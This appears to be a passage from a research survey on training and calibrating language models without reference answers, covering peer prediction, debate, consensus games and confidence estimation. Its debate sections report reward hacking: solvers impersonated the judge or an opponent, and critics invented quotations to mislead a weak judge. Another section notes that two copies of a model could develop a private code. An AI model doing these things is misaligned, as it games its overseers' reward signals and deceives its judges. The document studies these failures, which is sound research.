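| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

On the first three datasets, accuracy improves less over the best single model than over the other voting methods. The two weaker discriminators gained the most. One rose from 42% to 69% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and ended close to the strongest discriminator. On GPQA, which has four-option questions, the final accuracy is still below the 25% expected from random guessing. The experiments compare only accuracy and include no model trained on reference answers.

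### Training with the Bayesian Truth Serum

Mytsyk and colleagues use the Bayesian Truth Serum as the reward in GRPO, with samples from a single model as the participants. They aim to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user instead of giving the answer the model's knowledge supports. Each prompt contains a true-or-false question and the user's opinion. Each sample answers the question and predicts what percentage of the samples will answer "true". The program then computes the reward from the group's answers and predictions, without a reference answer.

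Under pressure, the model changed its answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% after, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues also compared peer prediction with training on reference answers, which Qiu and colleagues did not do. They report that their reward matched GRPO trained on correctness. It also did about as well as two methods that fine-tune on labelled data and better than a third, but used considerably more compute. The questions had only two possible answers, and the model already answered most of them correctly, so the result may not extend to harder questions.

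Training on the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy, but by less than training on the full reward. Training without the prediction score didn't reduce it.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tested three other peer-prediction rewards. Honesty is an equilibrium under all four, but only two of them worked.

| Reward | Honesty is among the best-paid equilibria | Rarer answers earn more | Reduced sycophancy |
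|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | No | No | No |
| Randomised Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | Yes | No | No |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | Yes | Yes |

So an equilibrium proof was a poor guide to what training would do. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the extra reward for rarer answers caused the improvement, which makes sense if most samples agree with the user and a few don't. They call this a conjecture because it rests on four rewards and one dataset.

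The theory treats the samples as agents with private information, but that information comes from the model's own beliefs. If every sample gives the same wrong answer and predicts that all the others will too, every reward is zero. GRPO learns from differences between rewards, so these samples provide no training signal to change the answer. The predictions also estimate how often the model gives an answer, not how likely that answer is to be correct. A model that answers "true" in 90% of its samples gets the best prediction score by stating 90%, even if the right answer is "false".

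## Debate and other games between two roles

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it predicts other answers, without weighing the reasons for it. In debate, two copies of a model defend different answers to the same question, and a judge reads their arguments and picks a winner. Training then makes the winning arguments more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. A judge who can't find the flaw in a wrong answer may recognise it when the other debater points it out.

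Suppose one copy of the model argues that the Eiffel Tower's iron came from the Forges de Pompey and the other argues that it came from Australia. The first can quote a passage that names the ironworks, while the second has to quote something irrelevant or invent a source. The right answer is easier to defend if the judge can tell real evidence from invented, but otherwise the more persuasive copy wins.

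### Training debaters on the judge's confidence

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had found most tempting. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge picked a winner and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that this choice was right.

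The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The original model was overconfident when asked for probabilities, and it agreed with a lone persuader 72% of the time, even though the persuader was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human verdicts from two earlier debate studies and measured its confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name, rather than by a percentage it wrote out. This made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts.

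The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, which first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then practised against itself.

1. A program picks one side of a debate to train.
2. Each time that side has to speak, the model writes two alternative speeches.
3. The debate continues separately from each speech, which gives four complete debates after two turns.
4. The judge gives its confidence in the chosen side at the end of each debate. The reward for a speech is the average confidence over the debates that follow from it.
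5. A modified form of DPO trains the model to prefer the speech with the higher reward.

Standard DPO uses only the fact that one speech was better. The modified version also uses the size of the difference. If two speeches earn r₁ and r₂, training aims for a preference for the first of

1/(1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

Suppose the judge's final confidence is 90% and 70% in the two debates that follow the first opening speech, and 70% and 50% in the two that follow the second. The speeches' rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so the target preference for the first speech is 80%.

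This procedure only compares speeches for the same side, and it trains both sides of every question, so the model learns to argue better for right and wrong answers alike rather than to work out which answer is right. Any benefit has to come from helping the judge choose correctly. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned by imitation. The fully trained debaters won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, compared with 31% for the imitation-only debaters, and their speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words. Since the judge never trained on these debaters' speeches, the improvement must have come from the speeches.

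### Persuasion without an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. A program assigns the consultant the correct answer half the time. After the same kind of training, the judge sided with the consultant in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but became no more accurate. The consultant also quoted less of the story, although this result was noisy, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated material from its first.

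The consultants seem to have learned what works on one particular judge. When GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the trained judge, while the correlation for consultants was only 0.51.

Two further comparisons show where debate's advantage comes from. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
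|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gap comes from the judge reading a case for both answers. Rebuttal seems to add little, because debates with only one speech per side led to equally accurate verdicts. This is a problem for the original argument for debate, which relied on debaters exposing flaws in each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues reply that an opponent still matters during training, since an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one. A trick that works equally well for both answers also gives neither debater an advantage, whereas a consultant can benefit from it every time.

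### Which labels debate training uses

Arnesen and colleagues rewarded debaters with the judge's confidence and chose the learning rate by win rate, neither of which requires ground-truth labels. But they used labels in three other places, even though they describe the gain in judge accuracy as needing no ground-truth supervision.

The first is the choice of answers to debate. Every debate included the correct answer, so one side always defended the truth. A developer without reference answers would have to take both candidates from a model, which might give Australia and Sweden as the source of the iron. The judge would then have to choose between two false answers, and training would reward persuasive arguments for both.

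The judge was trained on people's verdicts, which are human labels but not reference answers, and can be wrong. Arnesen and colleagues used reference answers to measure the judge's accuracy and calibration. Without this check, a developer could see that the debaters were winning more often but not whether the judge was choosing the right answer more often.

### Training a model against its own critic

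One copy of the model can write its own answer while another copy criticises it, so the developer doesn't have to choose two answers in advance. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model this way on competition-style maths problems. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's judgments as rewards. The solver writes a solution, the critic responds, and a weaker judge with fixed weights votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is the rest, so the judge's verdict serves as a pseudo-label for the solver's answer.

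A short calculation shows when correctness pays in this game. Suppose the judge accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. A solver that is right with probability p earns, on average,

b + p(a − b).

If a is 0.9, b is 0.3 and p is 0.7, the solver's average reward is 0.72, and raising p by ten percentage points adds 0.06. If the solver then learns a way of writing that raises a to 0.98 and b to 0.88, its reward rises to 0.95 without it solving any more problems, and the same improvement in accuracy adds only 0.01. The critic's role is to keep b low so that greater accuracy still increases the solver's reward substantially.

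Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

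| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on reference answers. Kenton and colleagues used no reference answers in the debate reward, but they used them to find each run's peak. A developer without labels couldn't do this, so the researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training might partly explain why the accuracy lasted. Matches between earlier and later versions are evidence against this, because both players seemed to have mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training.

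### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its replies grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticism. Kenton and colleagues expect this to be the usual outcome unless the developer restricts the players. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error in full. A developer can at least notice this failure without reference answers, because the critic wins nearly every debate.

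The critic's objections also don't reliably show whether it judges the solution to be wrong, so a developer can't rely on them when training a model to hedge. In one version, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only for votes against the solver. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and make false claims about it, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped, and the weakened judge then trained it almost as well as the normal judge did without this extra turn. The judge went back to examining the mathematics, though the solver's replies also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations.

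In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic using reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This suggests that the judge can limit how well debate works even when the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026) on an easier set of maths problems. There, debate training raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false criticisms.

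Even an honest opponent may not help the judge if an argument is too long or complicated to follow. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger debaters might learn to make such arguments. Theorists have proposed protocols that break them into parts, but neither of these training experiments tested one.

### How accurate the verdicts are as labels

A debate verdict is useful as a pseudo-label only if it is more accurate than a judgment the developer could get without debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any model. A strong model wrote an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The comparison was a form of consultancy in which the strong model chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. The table shows the change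 in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

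In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. A developer could use these two conditions to predict whether debate will help, although measuring how well the critic and judge classify answers requires reference answers. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

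Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. This lowers b in the formula above, the error that rewards persuasion. Further rounds of argument didn't improve the verdicts, so a developer could get most of the benefit from one answer, one critique and one verdict. But this test used fixed models, and the extra turn in Kenton and colleagues' experiment helped when training had taught the critic to bluff.

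Debate can also improve the supervisor that produces the labels. Kenton and colleagues cite Lang and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a weak supervisor on data from stronger debaters as part of research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

### Human judges and calibration

Human verdicts can be much less accurate than these results might suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy had no significant effect. Judges chose between two statements, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If a developer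 trained on the verdicts after debate, more than 40% of the labels would be wrong.

A weighted combination of several human verdicts gave 65.3% accuracy. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related claims that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was far from statistically significant.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges started with much higher accuracy than the human judges, which left less room for improvement.

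Carro and colleagues found that people's most confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than the rest. This suggests that a developer could get better pseudo-labels by keeping only those verdicts, though doing so would also remove the hardest questions. The finding supports selective prediction, but it is not evidence for calibration.

Arnesen and colleagues come closer to training calibration, but they do so in the judge rather than the debaters. A debater's reward rises with the judge's confidence in its assigned answer, regardless of how likely that answer is to be right. Admitting doubt would probably lower the reward, so debate training alone gives the debater no reason to hedge, even if it produces a well-calibrated judge.

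### Bringing a generator and a checker into agreement

The consensus game rewards both roles for agreeing, whereas debate gives them opposite goals. A model can contradict itself by giving an answer when asked a question and then rejecting the same answer when asked whether it is correct. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats these two ways of asking as a generator and a checker, and looks for an answer that both support.

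1. A program lists candidate answers and secretly chooses the word "correct" or "incorrect", each half of the time.
2. The generator sees the word and picks a candidate that fits it.
3. The checker sees only the candidate and guesses the word.
4. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it isn't.

These rules alone don't favour the truth. In the paper's example, the question is where Barack Obama was born. The generator could pick Nairobi when told to give a correct answer and Honolulu when told to give an incorrect one, while the checker judges Nairobi correct and Honolulu incorrect. Both would earn the full reward every time, so this is an equilibrium.

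Jacob and colleagues deal with this by penalising each player for moving away from its starting beliefs, which come from the model's original probabilities. A setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. Once play settles, the generator's probability of choosing answer y as correct is proportional to

(starting probability of y) × e^(D(y)/2λ),

where D(y) is the probability the checker gives to y being correct. The checker's beliefs shift towards the generator's in the same way.

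Suppose the candidates for the Eiffel Tower question are Australia and the Forges de Pompey ironworks. The generator starts with 60% on Australia and 40% on the ironworks when asked for a correct answer, and the reverse when asked for an incorrect one. The checker starts by giving the ironworks an 80% chance of being correct and Australia 20%. Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1. With the checker's starting probabilities, the formula gives Australia a weight of 0.6 × e¹, or 1.6, and the ironworks 0.4 × e⁴, or 21.8. The generator's probability for the ironworks rises from 40% to 93%, and then to about 99% after both players adjust repeatedly.

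The checker prevailed here only because its belief was stronger. If the generator had started with 80% on Australia and the checker with only 60% on the ironworks, both would have settled on Australia. If both had started by favouring Australia, the game could not have corrected them. The 99% is also useless as a confidence estimate, since it came from two uncertain and conflicting beliefs.

The game reranks the candidate answers without changing the model's weights, so it isn't a training method. It uses no reference answers, but it can't recover a right answer missing from the list. To train with it, a developer would have to treat the winning answers as pseudo-labels, which could reinforce any error the two roles share.

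### The Bayesian decoding game

*Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) modifies the consensus game. In its Bayesian decoding game, the generator and checker must agree on the order of all the candidates, and they lose some reward if their probabilities differ. Each player also responds to the other's most recent strategy instead of the average of the other's strategies over all earlier rounds. In the paper's illustration, the players agreed within about 100 rounds, compared with 3,000 in the consensus game.

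Players that agree faster may still agree on something false. Zhang and colleagues prove that the basic version of their game has n! equilibria for n candidates (24 for four candidates), because the players can agree on any order. Like Jacob and colleagues, they rely on the model's starting beliefs to lead the players to a good equilibrium.

A second stage looks for answers that seem right but may not be. It combines each candidate's correctness score with a separate score for how clear and unambiguous the text is. It marks a candidate as specious if its label switches between "correct" and "incorrect" as clarity gets more weight. This may catch a muddled answer, but "Australia" would probably pass because it is clear.

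The table compares accuracy for LLaMA-13B, a small model from 2023, when each method ranks the options in multiple-choice tests.

| Dataset | Generator alone | Checker alone | Consensus game | Bayesian decoding game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% | 46.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.2% | 65.0% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.9% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| RACE-High | 47.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% | 60.3% |

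Both games did better than either role alone on all four tests, so the two roles' beliefs seem to contain different useful information. The Bayesian version was on average 1.1 points more accurate than the consensus game across these tests and two model sizes. On GSM8K, LLaMA-13B scored 22.5% with an ordinary majority vote, 23.0% with the consensus game and 22.7% with the Bayesian version, so neither game gave a meaningful improvement.

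Pushing the generator and checker to agree can also make a good checker worse. On HHH, a test of whether models prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, LLaMA-13B's checker scored 69.2% alone but 61.1% after the consensus game. Keeping the checker closer to its starting probabilities, and the generator less close to its own, raised the score to 70.6%. Without reference answers, a developer would have had no obvious way to know that these settings needed changing.

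### Games scored by their own rules

Some games need neither a judge nor a search for agreement because a program can determine who has won. In Taboo, one player describes a secret word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. A program checks whether the clues follow the rules and whether the guess matches. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) used the outcomes of such games, with language models playing every role, to train Llama-3.1-8B.

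The program dealt the card, so it can use the secret word as a reference answer that nobody has to research or annotate. A developer can create thousands of rounds with little effort, as long as a program can check the outcome. This doesn't help with a question such as where the ironworks was, because the program has no stored answer to check against.

Horst and colleagues trained the model on seven games, including Taboo and three versions of Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word from feedback on earlier guesses. They held back eight others, such as map navigation games. They multiplied the share of games in which the model followed the rules by the average quality of its play in those games. A model that followed the rules in 80% of its games and succeeded in half of those would score 40 out of 100. They also tested the model's grammar, reasoning, social understanding, general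 knowledge and instruction following.

They compared supervised fine-tuning on recorded play with GRPO, using DPO as a further baseline. Their main conclusion was that supervised fine-tuning made the model better at new rounds of the games it had trained on but worse at other skills, while GRPO gave more balanced improvements without this loss. This may be because imitation pushes a model towards someone else's wording as well as their strategy, while GRPO mostly adjusts what the model already does.

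Gathering information helps players win these games. A first guess in Wordle is almost certainly wrong, and a player succeeds by using the feedback to narrow the choices. Guessing to get feedback resembles deciding to search before answering, but the score depends only on valid play and success, so a player gains nothing by saying how likely its guess is to be right.

The players in Taboo win or lose together, as they do in collaborative self-play, so they could use a private code instead of good descriptions. For example, two copies of a model might learn to use "quartz" as the clue for "ugly" without breaking the rule about forbidden words. Horst and colleagues argue that the game pushes the model to communicate normally, because success requires language both players understand. But when the players are copies of one model, only the other copy has to understand the clue. A developer could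 check for a private code by pairing the trained model with a different model, which would not know the code.

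## Obtaining a confidence estimate without reference answers

Debate and Taboo give a model no target for its stated confidence. The usual target, the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, requires reference answers. Without them, a developer can count how many sampled answers agree, compare the model's probabilities with another model's, or check whether its probabilities for related questions are consistent.

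### Agreement as a target

Suppose a model without a search tool answers the Eiffel Tower question 20 times. It names the Forges de Pompey in 14 answers, with varied wording, Australia in 4 and Sweden in 2. The target confidence is then 14/20, or 0.7, for the Forges de Pompey and 0.2 for Australia.

To count the answers, a program has to group those that mean the same thing, such as "Forges de Pompey" and "It came from the ironworks at Pompey". It puts two answers in one group only if each implies the other in the context of the question, and it usually uses a second language model to check this.

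Semantic entropy summarises the groups in one number per question. If group i contains a share p_i of the samples, the semantic entropy is

−Σ_i p_i ln p_i.

In the example, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all 20 answers had the same meaning, and about 3.0 if they all had different meanings. Ordinary entropy exaggerates the uncertainty because it treats every wording as a different answer. If the 14 answers about the ironworks used seven wordings twice each, the ordinary entropy would be 2.16.

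### Fine-tuning a model to abstain

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy to teach Llama-3-8B when to say "I don't know".

1. The model answers each training question once at a low temperature, which gives its standard answer.
2. It answers ten more times at a high temperature, and a program computes the semantic entropy of these answers.
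3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the training target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target is the standard answer, whether or not it is right.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on these targets.

They compared this with R-Tuning, an earlier method that uses reference answers and sets the target to "I don't know" whenever the standard answer is wrong. To score a model that gets C of D questions right and I wrong, and abstains on the rest, they used

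√[(I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²].

Lower scores are better. A model that answers every question gets a score equal to its error rate, so 70% accuracy gives 0.30. A model that always abstains scores 0.71.

| Training target | Full sentences, familiar data | Short answers, familiar data | Full sentences, new data | Short answers, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
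| Reference answers (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| Entropy of wordings | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy, small model groups answers | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3-70B groups answers | 0.364 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.473 |

Semantic entropy beat reference answers in all four settings when the larger model grouped the answers. When the smaller model grouped them, semantic entropy made the original model slightly worse at answering in full sentences.

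The comparison favours semantic entropy in two ways. First, Tjandra and colleagues trained a model at each of nine thresholds and kept the one that scored best on validation questions with reference answers, so the method as they ran it isn't label-free. R-Tuning had no threshold to choose. Second, R-Tuning relied on a single answer to each question, so a lucky guess counted as knowledge. Using the share of correct answers among the ten samples would have made better use of the same labels.

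In a later comparison, however, R-Tuning scored higher than fine-tuning on semantic entropy in six of eight cases. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained two models on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, and tested them on it and three other datasets. Their score is higher when a model still answers the questions it got right before training and abstains on those it got wrong.

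An and Xu's method uses reinforcement learning and scores each answer separately, because the model can give both a common answer and a rare one to the same question. The model writes an answer and then "sure" or "unsure". It receives a confidence reward for saying "sure" when at least five of its ten samples share the answer's meaning, or "unsure" when fewer do. On TriviaQA, which wasn't in the training data, Llama3-8B scored 70.8 with this method and 49.5 with R-Tuning. On ParaRel, it scored higher with R-Tuning, at 79.0 compared with 74.3.

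This method still needs reference answers, because the total reward includes a bonus for correct answers. When An and Xu set the bonus to zero, the model abstained on almost everything. It could earn the full confidence reward either by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them all "unsure" or by repeating one wrong answer and marking it "sure".

Both tricks work by changing the answers. A developer could block them by measuring agreement once, before training, and then training only the stated confidence, much as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did with reference answers. The measurement also has to come before any training that rewards agreement, because such training pushes agreement towards 100% on every question.

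### Calibrating from pairs of answers

Twenty samples give only a rough target. If the true rate of agreement is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about ten points. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because reasoning models may write over a thousand words per sample. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) shows that two answers per question can be enough if there are many questions. The method leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate step that converts a raw score, such as the average probability of the answer's tokens, into a confidence.

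1. For each unlabelled question, the model writes two answers independently.
2. A program records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. It sorts the questions by the raw score of the first answer and fits a curve to the 0s and 1s that may rise or stay level but never fall.
4. For a new question, the model answers once, and the program reads the confidence from the curve.

For example, suppose five questions, sorted from lowest to highest score, have comparison results of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third results are out of order, so the fit averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. A single comparison reveals little about a question, but if answers with a certain score match a second sample 70% of the time, the average over many comparisons at that score will be close to 0.7.

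Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. They also trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to produce a better raw score, using five answers per question. The table gives calibration error in percentage points and the average Brier loss.

| Source of confidence | Error, maths | Error, other questions | Brier loss |
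|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10.2 | 29.3 | 0.222 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 13.5 | 40.1 | 0.281 |
| Token probabilities, adjusted using pairs | 4.5 | 9.4 | 0.167 |
| Classifier's score, adjusted using pairs | 4.5 | 12.3 | 0.159 |
| Agreement with 100 samples for every new question | 3.7 | 14.4 | 0.125 |
| Classifier and adjustment trained on reference answers | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.147 |

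On maths, pairs of answers did nearly as well as reference answers, but on the other questions they left three to six more points of error. The row for 100 samples helps to explain this gap, because that many samples measure agreement quite precisely. Most of the 14.4 points of calibration error in that row must therefore be a real difference between how often the model agrees with itself and how often it is right. Adjusted scores have a lower calibration error, probably because they pool many questions, so overconfidence on some offsets underconfidence on others. But the Brier loss, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, is lowest with 100 samples.

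Zollo and colleagues used the same settings for all 36 combinations of model and dataset, so they needed labels only to evaluate the results. They also have a guarantee that covers part of the error. At any level of confidence,

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the first term on the right, averaged over new questions, shrinks towards zero as the number of calibration questions n grows. The bound falls roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The proof does not bound the second term, and they acknowledge that their method inherits any mistake the model makes consistently.

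The adjustment can also fail on unfamiliar questions. When the calibration questions came from one maths dataset and the test questions from the other, adjusted token probabilities had an error of 14.0 points, compared with 10.1 without adjustment. The classifier's adjusted score transferred better, with an error of 9.5.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and reason. Post-training often makes a model more accurate but overconfident. *BaseCal*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), takes the confidence from the base model instead. The post-trained model generates an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. Another version needs less compute because it learns to predict the base model's internal state from the post-trained model's,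 so a user doesn't have to run both.

The table shows calibration error in percentage points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Temperature scaling, the comparison method that uses reference answers, applies a single number to make all the model's probabilities more or less extreme.

| Dataset | Its own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
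| MMLU | 10.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| WebQuestions | 38.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| Natural Questions | 45.3 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| SQuAD | 52.6 | 29.6 | 9.1 |

The base model came close to temperature scaling on two datasets. On the other three, it removed about half of the error, leaving 19 to 30 points. A developer without labels couldn't tell which result to expect on a new set of questions.

The approach also seems to fail for reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues had the base versions of five Qwen3 models score the post-trained models' answers. When the base models read the whole response, including the reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Without the reasoning, the AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance. They suggest that long chains of reasoning are too unlike anything the base model would write for its probabilities to reflect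 correctness.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the base model only to choose a temperature for the post-trained model. Its method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), finds the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on multiple-choice questions where both models pick the same option. It excludes questions where they disagree, because the base model's low confidence there may only mean that it can't answer a question the post-trained model can.

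### When two models can't both be right

BaseCal and DACA don't guarantee an improvement. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves when a guarantee is possible. It considers a strong "primary" model with poor calibration and a weaker "reference" model assumed to be calibrated. The two models are mutually calibrated if some assignment of outcomes, consistent with how often each pair of predictions occurs, would make both calibrated. An improvement can be guaranteed if and only if they are not mutually calibrated.

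In their example, both models estimate the probability that an investment will double in value. The primary model assigns 10% to half of the cases (group A) and 70% to the other half (group B). The reference model always assigns 50%. If the primary model were calibrated, 40% of the investments would double, but if the reference model were calibrated, 50% would, so at least one of the models is miscalibrated.

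Kong and colleagues compare this contradiction to arbitrage. Someone who bets against each model at the odds implied by its probabilities, with stakes of 1, gains 0.4 on every case in group A and loses 0.2 on every case in group B, whatever happens to the investments. The average profit is 0.1.

Their algorithm removes the contradiction with the smallest possible change to the primary model's predictions.

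1. Run both models on unlabelled questions and record how often each pair of predictions occurs.
2. Find all the ways of replacing the primary model's predictions that are compatible with a calibrated reference. In the example, these are all the pairs of probabilities for A and B that average 50%.
3. Choose the replacement closest to the original predictions, measuring distance with the chosen scoring rule. For the Brier loss, this is squared distance.

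The closest pair to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%. If the true rates in the two groups are x and y, the change lowers the average Brier loss by

½[(x − 0.1)² − (x − 0.2)²] + ½[(y − 0.7)² − (y − 0.8)²] = 0.1(x + y) − 0.09.

If the reference is calibrated, then x + y = 1, so the loss falls by 0.01 whatever x and y are. In general, the guaranteed reduction is the distance between the original predictions and the compatible set, and no method can guarantee a larger reduction from the same information.

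A lower Brier loss doesn't always mean better calibration. If half of the investments in each group double, the original predictions are off by 40 and 20 points and the new ones by 30 and 30, so the calibration error is 30 points in both cases. A reference that always gives 50% contains information only about the overall average. One that gives different probabilities to different questions restricts the compatible set further and can correct more.

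Kong and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with base models as references. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

| Model and test | Primary | Reference | Kong and colleagues | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 12.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 13.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
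| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 25.3 | 2.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 21.0 | 3.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 16.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 16.9 | 13.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 11.1 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and the method beat temperature scaling in three of the six cases, though it used no labels to fit the adjustment. It did worst with LLaMA. The base LLaMA model had the lowest calibration error of the three models on both tests, but it was less informative because it gave low confidence unusually often. The computation grows with the number of possible predictions, so Kong and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible for open-ended answers.

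### How to know that the reference is better

The contradiction between 40% and 50% shows that at least one model is miscalibrated, but not which one. If 40% of the investments double, the primary model's average was correct, and moving to 20% and 80% raises the Brier loss by 0.01. In this example, the change helps only if the true average is above 45%. Kong and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for imperfect references. Its guarantee weakens as the reference's calibration error grows, and can disappear.

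They suggest two grounds for trusting a reference, one of which is experience with similar models. Tan, Yang and colleagues found that base models were better calibrated than their post-trained versions in three model families. In one of these, Olmo2, every stage of post-training they checked made calibration worse. But they measured this on questions with reference answers, and it may not hold for questions nobody can grade. The failure with Qwen3's reasoning shows that experience with one kind of model can mislead a developer about another.

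The other is a small set of labelled questions, which Kong and colleagues use to compare the two models but not to fit the adjustment. In the investment example, 100 known outcomes would estimate the true average only to within about ten percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish 40% from 50%.

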